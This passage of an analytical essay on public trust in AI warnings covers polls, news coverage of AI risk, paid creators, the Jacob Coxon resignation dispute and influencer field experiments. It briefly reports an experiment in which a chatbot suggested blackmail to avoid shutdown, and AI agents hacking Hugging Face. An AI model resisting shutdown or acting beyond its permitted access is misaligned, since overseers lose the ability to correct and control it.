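For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the public relations firm Edelman surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated how much they trusted different kinds of people "to tell you the truth about generative AI", meaning AI that produces content such as text and images. Edelman counted the top four points of a nine-point scale as trust.

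| Trusted to tell the truth about generative AI | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My friends and family | 69% | 88% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| Someone like me | 78% | 87% | 62% | 68% | 68% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 72% | 87% | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| My CEO (employees only) | 67% | 83% | 46% | 52% | 50% |
| CEOs | 54% | 83% | 33% | 32% | 27% |
| Government leaders | 38% | not asked | 29% | 28% | 24% |

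Chinese respondents rated every group highly, so the differences within a country are more informative than the differences between countries. Respondents trusted scientists and AI researchers more than CEOs on AI by 28 points in the UK, 26 in the US, 22 in Germany and 18 in Brazil, but by only 4 in China. In the US, 27% trusted CEOs in general, close to the 24% who told Quinnipiac a year later that they had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but Americans may rate AI leaders as they rate other people who run large companies.

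In every country Edelman surveyed except Brazil, more people say they trust friends and family about AI than say they trust scientists, though in China the gap is only one point. Few friends and relatives can know much about how AI works, but Edelman's question measures honesty, not competence.

Familiarity appears to increase trust even in executives. Half of American employees trusted their own CEO to tell the truth about AI, almost twice the share of Americans who trusted CEOs overall. Technical knowledge seems to help too. In November 2023, Edelman (2024) asked people in 26 countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about new technologies in general. On average, 74% trusted scientists and 74% trusted "someone like me", while 66% trusted companies' technical experts, 51% trusted CEOs, 47% trusted journalists and 45% trusted government leaders. If the same holds for AI, the public may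 be readier to believe a warning from an engineer at an AI company than one from its CEO.

Edelman's list for AI has no entry for creators, so it cannot be used to compare them with scientists or CEOs. Adding "influencers" to the list would be of limited help, because a viewer might have a low opinion of influencers and still believe the one they watch every week, much as employees trust their own CEO more than people trust CEOs in general. Pollsters would learn more by asking respondents to name a creator they follow and then asking whether they would believe that person about AI.

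Low trust in officials as sources does not stop people from wanting the government to act. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party would handle it better, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compares more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Trust in a government to make and enforce rules is weak evidence of whether people would believe a minister who told them AI was dangerous.

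Polls find substantial support for letting independent experts set rules for AI. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young Americans wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. Respondents seem to have had to pick one answer, so those who picked the government may trust experts too, although Lahiri treats the 36% as a further sign of distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Americans also want expert knowledge to feature in the debate. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 would devote 57% of public debate on AI policy to science and 42% to the public's values.

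Edelman sells companies advice on how to win trust. One conclusion it drew from the 2025 survey is that companies should "speak through peers", a theme its head, Richard Edelman (2025), took up in a *Fortune* commentary, *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*. Edelman's business is no reason to doubt the percentages, but a sponsor's interests affect which questions it asks. The firm wanted to know what would make people embrace AI, so it analysed how trust relates to enthusiasm for the technology and did not ask whose warnings people believe.

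### Trusting a leader and believing a warning

The most direct poll question about warnings comes from Politico. The London firm Public First put it to 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought such warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and about a quarter chose neither answer.

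The poll's question about warnings concerns sincerity, and a person can think Amodei sincere but mistaken. It therefore does not support the conclusion Landymore (2026) draws from the poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The question's two answers are also compatible, because a leader can believe a warning and benefit from the publicity. Some of the 26% may think that AI could destroy humanity and that companies exploit this danger to sell their products. The same poll found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but they could have reached that view without listening to any company leader.

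Distrust of AI leaders does not stop many people from fearing AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans surveyed had little or no trust in the leaders, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if the other 27% all distrusted the leaders, 47% of respondents would have both distrusted them and worried about human survival. The real share is probably higher, since 47% is the smallest possible overlap.

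A similar calculation, rougher because it combines two polls, suggests that at least a quarter of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future holds much the same position.

Believing AI leaders' warnings can even be a reason to distrust them. Amodei says that companies, including his own, are building dangerous systems too fast. Anyone who believes him has good reason to tell CNBC that they do not trust AI leaders to act responsibly. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) says that most American voters do not trust AI leaders "to make decisions in society's best interests", and the same reasoning applies to this wording. Low trust on questions like these may therefore mean either that the public rejects the leaders' warnings or that it believes them.

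Other wordings combine different judgements in one question. For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked people whether they agree that the leaders of American AI companies are "generally credible and trustworthy". Someone who finds them credible on the technology but doesn't trust them with power would have to reject a statement they half agree with. The survey also has two more useful items, which separately cover whether companies are upfront about the risks of their products and whether they sincerely want to limit harm.

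The wording of a poll question can affect trust ratings more than who is being rated. Among Americans, AI scientists scored 53% when Edelman asked about telling the truth, 28% when Annenberg asked whether they are trustworthy, and 12% when Annenberg asked about acting in people's best interest. Edelman's figure is not directly comparable with the other two because its category also included scientists outside AI, its scale was more generous, and its survey took place more than a year later. A journalist who cited only one of these figures could make public trust in AI researchers look high or low.

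A few pollsters have asked about statements instead of people. Blue Rose Research (2026), which polls for Democrats, asked voters how far they trusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI will create economic gains for everyone, and reported that voters were suspicious. If people doubt leaders' reassurances but think their warnings sincere, they may be treating the warnings as statements against interest. To test this, a pollster would need to ask the same people about a warning and a reassurance from the same leader. Citing company leaders may also persuade only part of the public. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that, in message tests for a campaign on AI policy, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

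General respect for science does little to predict how worried people are about AI. Eom and colleagues sorted their respondents by how much authority they grant to science, including whether they trust it to produce reliable knowledge and think scientists should have a say in public decisions. Among those who granted it the least, 53% put AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society, compared with 48% of those who granted it the most. The groups differed far more over benefits, which 18% of the first and 37% of the second rated highly. If people worried mainly because scientists told them to, one would expect more worry among those who respect science most. But scientists disagree about AI, so respect for science could lead one person to Hinton's view and another to LeCun's.

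Even a strong link between trust and worry would not show which came first. Someone who trusts Bengio may have come to fear AI because of what he says, or may trust him because they already feared AI and he agrees with them. A pollster would get the same answers either way. To distinguish the two, researchers need to give similar groups of people the same warning, attributed to a different speaker for each group, and compare how far each group's beliefs change.

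## Who delivers AI warnings in the press and online

Most people hear warnings about AI from journalists or from creators they follow. To find out whose messages reach the public, researchers use content analysis. They take a sample of articles and record whom journalists quote, which risks the articles mention and how positive they sound. Since at least 2018, such studies have found that journalists quote company executives more often than academics.

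### Whom journalists quote

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Industry supplied a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as government and nearly twice as many as academia. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* puts academia's share at about 17%. The institute's later review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a very similar situation in Canada.

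An analysis published by Tech Policy Press found that 67% of the people The New York Times quoted on AI worked in commercial technology. Those the newspaper called experts on what a system could do were typically company insiders, while experts from universities and non-profits appeared less often and usually as sceptics.

The broadest recent count comes from CARMA, a firm that sells media analysis to companies and their PR departments. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 countries and territories between January and June 2026. In its chart of commentators, chief executives made up 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14%, and creators and campaign groups 3% each. Sanchis writes in the summary that chief executives were "almost half" of all commentators, but the chart doesn't support that.

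| Analysis | News covered | Industry or executives | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, 2018 | 33% of sources | About 17% |
| Tech Policy Press | The New York Times | 67% of people quoted | Part of the other 33% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, early 2026 | 55% of commentators | 14% |

These figures don't show that industry's share has grown since 2018, because each analysis used different outlets and categories. They are also a poor guide to who delivers warnings, because they put Amodei predicting a catastrophe in the same category as a retailer's chief executive praising a chatbot. To measure that, a researcher would have to count warnings and record who gave each one.

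Amodei's rise in the news suggests that a conflict can draw more attention than a warning. Sanchis found that Anthropic's share of coverage among AI companies rose from 4% to 17% in a year, and attributed this to the company's clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. By then, Anthropic had been talking about safety for years. Among the ten leading voices in the sample, all chief executives, Amodei came third with 17% of the mentions, behind Musk (30%) and Altman (28%).

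CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries about whom they trusted when forming an opinion about AI. Academics were the most trusted and chief executives were among the least, although journalists quoted chief executives about twice as often as academics. The survey did not ask specifically about warnings.

### How the news covers existential risk

Existential risk gets less attention in the news than most other dangers of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks reported by news media in 27 countries into six types. Existential risks came fifth, behind risks to society, legal rights, content safety and people's thinking, and ahead only of risks to the environment.

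Sanchis's figures for early 2026 are similar. CARMA tracked 16 recurring storylines. AI as an existential threat was one of them, but the four most common were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. Among eight reasons for distrust in the coverage, job losses were the most common at 20%, and AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight came fifth at 13%. It also came fifth when CARMA asked the public which risks were serious. In that survey 40% chose it, but respondents could pick as many risks as they liked, so the two percentages are not comparable. CARMA's sample ends in June 2026, before the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents and the warnings that followed.

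AI news is more positive than negative in tone, but the gap is narrowing. Sanchis classed 57% of articles as positive in 2025 and 47% in early 2026, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative, with the rest neutral.

American journalism is more guarded. *Disappointment or hype?* found a cautious tone in three leading US dailies, which wrote more about everyday uses of AI than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it, which suggests that heavy reliance on company sources mostly brings readers good news about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which examines the morals of stories in 12,924 articles from 12 sources, identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American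 coverage compared with the rest of the world. But a cautionary story need not be about extinction. It could be about a lawyer who cited court cases invented by a chatbot.

When journalists do write about existential risk, they often compare it to something more familiar. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The newspapers conveyed fears for human survival by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and climate change. Such comparisons give readers a sense of how bad a disaster could be, but not of how likely it is. The comparison to climate change may also give AI warnings some of the authority of climate science, which rests on a much longer record of measurement.

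News outlets' politics affect which risks their audiences hear about. Brennen and Nielsen found that right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics in 2018, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which compares six countries, found that left- and right-leaning American outlets also prioritised different AI risks and used politicised language about them. Yet Walter and his co-authors found only a small gap between liberals' and conservatives' views of AI scientists in early 2025. Perhaps the outlets disagreed about which dangers mattered without turning their audiences against AI scientists.

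### Prominent AI figures and the public

The people who dominate the AI debate may not worry about the same things as their audience. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the fears and hopes of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The sample of Americans matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The researchers asked these participants to write down their fears and hopes, and extracted those of the prominent figures from *Time*'s published interviews.

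Jobs were the most common theme among both the public and prominent figures. The public's other main themes were better services such as medicine, irresponsible use of AI, higher productivity and misinformation. The prominent figures talked more about privacy, innovation and global conflict, and when they discussed irresponsible use, they stressed regulation.

To measure agreement more precisely, Moreira and colleagues picked 20 fears and 20 hopes from the interviews, showed them to participants in pairs, and asked which one they would rather have money spent on. The votes produced a ranking from the public's highest priority (0) to its lowest (1). For each group of prominent figures, the researchers averaged the ranks of the concerns its members had raised, giving more weight to those they raised more often. Suppose academics mentioned a concern ranked at 0.1 three times and a concern ranked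 at 0.5 once. Their score would be (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.2. A score of 0 means perfect agreement with the public, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

Prominent figures under 38 agreed with the public most, followed by academics and non-billionaires. Older figures agreed least, and billionaires and people who worked in Silicon Valley also ranked low. Women and people of colour on the list did not agree especially closely with their counterparts in the public sample.

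Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while prominent figures emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. The evidence for that motive is weak. *Time*'s reporters tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a political adviser would naturally talk about regulation. Participants wrote far more about jobs than about anything else, which complicates the claim about the public. They also read some of the prominent figures' views before voting, which may have moved their rankings closer to those views.

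### Paid creators

Campaigners who want the public to hear about extinction have started paying people who already have an audience. The Washington Post described the effort in an April 2026 report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, though not necessarily extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs to an audience that is about 70% women and partly in East Africa.

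The British non-profit ControlAI pays for individual videos on other people's YouTube channels. The videos on its own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

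The AI industry's allies use creators too. Wired has reported that Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the pro-industry political fund Leading the Future, has paid influencers for posts. Viewers have the same reasons to be cautious about both sides' campaigns. From a label such as "paid partnership", they can learn that the creator was paid, but not who funds the sponsor, whether the sponsor approved the script or whether the creator would have said the same without pay. Viewers need to know that ControlAI, which sponsors videos, exists to warn about AI and that Build American AI's backers have a stake in light regulation.

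Disclosure matters especially for creators because their audiences rely so much on a feeling of knowing them. A host's opinion can be far from a sponsor's. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously, so a viewer who took SciShow's sponsored episode as a sign that he was alarmed would have been wrong. In unsponsored interviews, he has spoken to both critics of AI hype and a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

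David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to Fortune (2025). Campaigners have spent heavily, but for a decade most of their money went to persuading elite institutions. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people would probably rank the donors' main worry higher. Sacks has since launched a political fund of his own. Experiments are needed to show whether either side's creators change minds, because view counts include people who stopped watching after a minute and people who already agreed.

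Creators without a sponsor also have to compete for attention, and the claims that attract it may not be the ones that best represent the evidence. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

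Spartz credits the new title with the extra millions of views, though he didn't run a controlled test, and YouTube videos sometimes take off late for other reasons. The experiment was the same under both titles, so they cannot reflect new evidence of danger. For the new title, Spartz chose the most frightening accurate detail over the paper's main finding.

The effect is larger when many creators do this. Suppose a hundred papers on AI safety come out in a year, each with one alarming detail and several reassuring ones. Creators who lead with the alarming details get more views and make more videos, while those who lead with the reassuring ones give up. Viewers then see a hundred alarming details, all true, and would see much the same if the research as a whole had become more reassuring. A frightening title is almost as likely to appear if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, so the title alone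 should hardly change a viewer's mind. Journalists and companies that sell AI face similar temptations. A company's marketing department will pick the most impressive detail for the same reason that Spartz picked the most frightening one.

### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached far more people than any sponsored video has. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 8 September 2026, in an article by Amrith Ramkumar that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Coxon, who trained new models, said he was leaving Anthropic because he feared that the industry's race to build self-improving AI would end in systems nobody could control. He thought this could happen by the end of 2027. The same evening he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

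His defenders and critics argued mostly about his standing. Like Bode, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire emphasised his short time at Anthropic and described him as an entry-level employee without specialised knowledge. But it also noted that he had spent about three years at OpenAI before joining, which is plenty of time to learn what colleagues believe.

Both sides could cite his finances. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, which could rise if his warning made AI look powerful to investors, or collapse if it led to the ban on more capable models that he thinks may be necessary. These opposing possibilities make it hard to see a clear financial motive.

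The Daily Wire went further and called the resignation an "op". It pointed out that officers of three organisations that favour AI regulation had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that all three organisations had financial links to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with anyone. The quick reposts are weak evidence against him, because groups that campaign on AI would share such a post at once even without a tip-off. The newsletter Obsolete replied that no covert campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good argument that money alone did not make the post spread, but allies may still have given it a first push. Coxon had obviously planned some publicity, since he spoke to a newspaper before he posted, but people who sincerely want to warn the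 public do that too.

A more serious complaint was that Coxon offered nothing anyone could check. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring danger signs. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed no private information about either company. Gizmodo reported that Coxon acknowledged he was not disclosing any secrets about what industry leaders believe. The speaker of New York's city council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, nonetheless asked him to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

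Much of the quarrel over Coxon's warning came from treating it as one claim when it contained three. He is a good witness to what people inside AI companies believe, and others soon backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10% (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Both still worked at Anthropic, so they had reason to be careful about what they said.

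Coxon is a weaker witness to his second claim, that neither company is acting responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors and was worried about where the pressure to race would lead. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Calling it irresponsible to build something without such a plan is a judgement about policy, which outsiders who know the same facts can also make.

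Insiders have no special proof of the third claim, that AI may cause human extinction. They have seen unreleased models, but Hubinger and Coxon were worried about systems that do not exist yet. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought it reckless to ignore them. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts argued the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. A reader can accept that argument without deciding whether to believe Coxon about extinction.

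The size of Coxon's audience is little evidence for or against any of these claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's complaint in May 2024 that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days and 150 million by 10 September, even though more senior people, including Hinton, had already given similar warnings.

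Evidence may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. But Lichtenberg also points to public anger over data centres and electricity bills, which has no bearing on whether AI will cause extinction. He suggests that an availability cascade may also have helped. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use that term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and keep hearing it because others find it plausible, which can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

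Lichtenberg mistakenly treats the 100 million views as 100 million accounts on X. One account can view a post many times, and some accounts are automated. The warning certainly reached beyond people who follow technology. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously, and an arts reporter asked Forlini what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". Others shared the post to mock it or to expose it as a publicity stunt, and the total includes the views they brought.

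## Field experiments on how online creators change opinions

Surveys of a creator's followers cannot show whether the creator changed their minds, because people choose whom to follow. *Political Content From Virtual 'Friends'* (Harff, 2022) surveyed 1,312 female followers of two German Instagram influencers who posted mostly about their daily lives but had also covered the humanitarian crisis in Yemen. Women who felt closer to the influencer were more likely to say that she had aroused their interest in politics. But the women were surveyed only once, so those who already cared about politics may have felt closer to an influencer who discussed it.

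In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different creators, whom they watch on their own phones in everyday life. The groups should start out alike in political interest, personality and everything else, apart from chance differences, which statistical tests allow for. If their opinions differ at the end, the creators are the likely cause.

### Five new creators in an election year

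Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, ran such an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and surveyed them in August. An algorithm then matched most participants with five creators they did not already follow, and the researchers encouraged them to follow those five until late December. The creators came from one of three pools of 20:

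- **Political creators** covered news and politics from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. About 77% of their videos were political.
- **Mostly apolitical creators** usually posted about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. All 20 were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten non-partisan videos each over a year on climate change, democracy, the economy or public health. These videos had a liberal message but did not back a party. About 20% of the pool's videos were political.
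- **Non-political creators** posted comedy, travel, animals and the like, and about 10% of their videos touched on politics.

Two more groups had no creators to follow. One received a text message and an email every two weeks summarising the issues the initiative's fellows could choose from. The other, the untreated group, received nothing.

Because few people would watch unfamiliar creators for months on a recommendation alone, the researchers paid a third of each creator group $20 every two weeks for correctly answering at least four of five questions about their creators' recent videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes themselves would not teach participants about it. Another third could earn $1 for each creator they followed, and the rest received only the recommendations. These weaker encouragements increased viewing by about 30% as much as the quizzes did, so the main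 results come from the people offered quizzes, about 360 in each creator group.

Those people reported watching 11 to 15 videos by each creator, or roughly 60 in all. The YouTube histories some of them shared were consistent with this, but also showed 9.5 times as much viewing in weeks when a quiz was open, so some participants were probably watching for the quizzes.

The researchers surveyed participants again in late October (just before the election) and in January 2025. About three-quarters completed each survey. An asterisk in the table marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the creators had no effect.

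| Outcome | Mostly apolitical, compared with untreated | Mostly apolitical, compared with non-political | Political, compared with untreated | Political, compared with non-political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about current politics, October (percentage points) | +10* | +5 | +19* | +14* |
| Liberal policy positions, October (standard deviations) | +0.05 | +0.15* | +0.03 | +0.12* |
| Liberal policy positions, January (standard deviations) | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
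| Gave to a liberal cause, January (percentage points) | +13* | +7* | +8* | +3 |
| Said they had voted for Kamala Harris (percentage points) | −2 | +2 | +3 | +6* |

The result for policy views depends heavily on which groups are compared. In October, people who followed political or mostly apolitical creators were more liberal than people who followed non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations after adjusting for more of the participants' characteristics. But neither group was clearly more liberal than the untreated group. Most of the gap came from people with non-political creators moving to the right. Chmel and colleagues think these people moved because they spent more time on social media while conservative content was doing well there, and that progressive creators offset the same drift in the other two groups. The gap had disappeared by January.

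The donations are better evidence of a lasting change. In January each participant chose how to donate $100 of the researchers' money among ten non-profit organisations, and the researchers carried out 50 randomly selected choices. In the untreated group, 61% gave to a liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people following mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those following political ones, or about 10 points on average. Compared with the group following non-political creators, the increases were only 7 and 3 points, and the 3-point increase could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave none of their own money, which made the donation an easy way to act on an opinion.

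Chmel and colleagues found no increase in voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activity. They are cautious about the rise in votes for Harris, because they saw nothing comparable in the House and Senate races. A study with this many outcomes will produce some false positives, so they corrected for 94 comparisons. After the correction, the strongest evidence was for the gains in political knowledge and the donations. For the shifts in policy and party attitudes, they put the chance of a false positive at up to 30%.

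Managers of the Better Internet Initiative were among the co-authors, and they had an interest in finding that its videos work. They could not see the data, however, and the academics had registered their hypotheses in advance.

### How small is 0.1?

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the views of 100 people follow a bell curve from conservative to liberal, someone in the middle who becomes more liberal by 0.1 standard deviations will pass about four people. If all 100 become more liberal by that amount, the number on the liberal side of an issue will rise from 50 to about 54. On the experiment's scales, which run from the most conservative answer to the most liberal, the October gap between the mostly apolitical and non-political groups was about 2 to 3 points out of 100, depending on the issue.

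Such a change would be too small to notice in a friend, but political persuasion rarely achieves more. Chmel and colleagues support this with other researchers' results. Watching CNN instead of Fox News for almost six hours a week over four weeks shifted attitudes slightly less than this. Seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican television advertisements raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 0.3 percentage points. A shift of four people in 100 could decide a close election if it lasted until they voted.

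### Trust, felt connection and the number of videos

People who watched creators whose videos were mostly apolitical shifted their policy views about as far as people who watched political creators, though they saw far fewer political videos. Of the 60 or so videos each person watched, about 12 would have been political in the mostly apolitical group and about 46 in the political group. If the total effects were equal, each political video from a mostly apolitical creator had almost four times the effect of one from a political creator.

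This calculation assumes that every video adds the same amount. If the first dozen videos about the cost of health care do most of the persuading and the next 30 mainly repeat them, political creators will look less persuasive per video even though their videos are just as good. The Better Internet Initiative's videos also dealt with the four issues the researchers used to measure policy positions, while political creators spent much of their time on politicians and the news. The researchers assigned participants to pools at random but did not randomize how the creators behaved, and the pools differed in style, topics and the creators' sex as well as in how much politics they contained.

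The mostly apolitical creators may have succeeded because participants trusted them more. Participants rated them as more trustworthy than the political creators, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in October and 0.29 in January. Perhaps a cook who occasionally mentions drug prices seems to have less of an agenda than a commentator who regularly attacks the same party.

A feeling of connection to the creators is a less likely explanation for this difference. Participants apparently trusted one kind of creator more without feeling that they knew them better. They felt only about 0.06 points closer to the mostly apolitical creators than to the political ones on a five-point scale, a gap well within what chance would produce.

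The main evidence that feeling connected to a creator matters comes from comparing viewers within the groups that followed progressive creators. Those who felt more connected to their creators showed larger effects, as did those who found them more trustworthy, informative or interesting. Chmel and colleagues conclude that parasocial connection, the one-sided sense of knowing a media figure, helped the creators persuade.

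This evidence is much weaker than the main result. The experiment randomly assigned which creators each person should follow, but not how close that person would feel to them, so the comparison has the same weaknesses as a survey of followers. Participants rated their creators after months of watching, and some may have warmed to a creator because they had come to agree with them. The four ratings also point the same way, which makes it hard to attribute the result to connection rather than trust or interest. The researchers had not planned this analysis and describe it as exploratory.

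To deal with the timing problem, the researchers predicted each person's ratings from characteristics measured before the experiment began. They found a similar pattern, but the estimates were less precise. Even so, the traits that make people likely to bond with a creator may also make them easy to persuade.

The text messages and emails provide a fairer test of whether the messenger matters, because they were randomly assigned and covered the same issues as the initiative's videos. The mostly apolitical creators outperformed the messages by 8 points on donations to liberal causes, but not clearly on policy positions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of viewers' connection to a creator either, since participants spent far longer watching videos than it takes to read five bullet points. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomize who forms the connection. For example,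 they could pay half the participants to watch a creator's cooking videos for three months, then show everyone the same video in which that creator talks about politics for the first time.

### A week on TikTok and four minutes of China

*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) found that political influencers had no apparent effect on young adults' attitudes. The participants in the 2023 experiment were political science students at the University of Missouri. One group watched popular videos that leaned Democratic, another watched popular videos that leaned Republican, and a third watched videos mostly of animals.

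Chmel and colleagues say this experiment lasted a month, but Michelangelo Landgrave, who helped run it, said it lasted a week in an interview for Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026). He also acknowledged in Campaigns & Elections' *TikTok Isn’t Changing Political Views, a New Study Suggests* that such a short study provides little evidence about long-term effects.

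The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Researchers who simply compare two groups need about 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, and few political science departments can recruit that many students. Researchers need fewer people if they ask the same questions beforehand, because they can then adjust for each person's initial opinions. The Missouri result is better evidence against a large, rapid change of opinion than against a small, slow one.

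Students who watched political videos from either side did end the week sadder, angrier and more anxious than those who watched animal videos. Landgrave told Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine that the influencers relied on emotion more than argument because their videos were so short. Videos about AI could have the same effect on mood, which would make polls harder to interpret. Pollsters often ask people how concerned they are about AI, and a week of frightening videos might raise reported concern by making viewers more anxious in general, even if they thought a catastrophe no more likely than before.

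Attitudes towards foreign countries can change much faster. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026, *Foreign influencer operations*) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds showed only entertainment, while others showed real videos by creators who portray China favourably or videos from Chinese state media. About a fifth of participants had to watch whatever appeared, while the rest could scroll past.

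The creators' videos improved Americans' opinions of China, including its economy and political system. State media videos made opinions of China worse, although the researchers had predicted an improvement. People watched both kinds of video at about the same rate, so attention does not explain the difference.

Viewers cannot develop a parasocial relationship with a stranger in four minutes, so creators can change opinions without one, at least briefly. One possible reason is that a travel vlogger seems to have less motive to praise China than the Chinese state broadcaster does. But the two sources also made different videos. Incerti and colleagues attribute the creators' success to both the messenger and the message, since the creators' most effective videos mostly showed how advanced the Chinese economy is. Creators are not always more effective than official sources, as the Finnish experiment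 on appeals to vote showed.

### What happens when viewers know about the money

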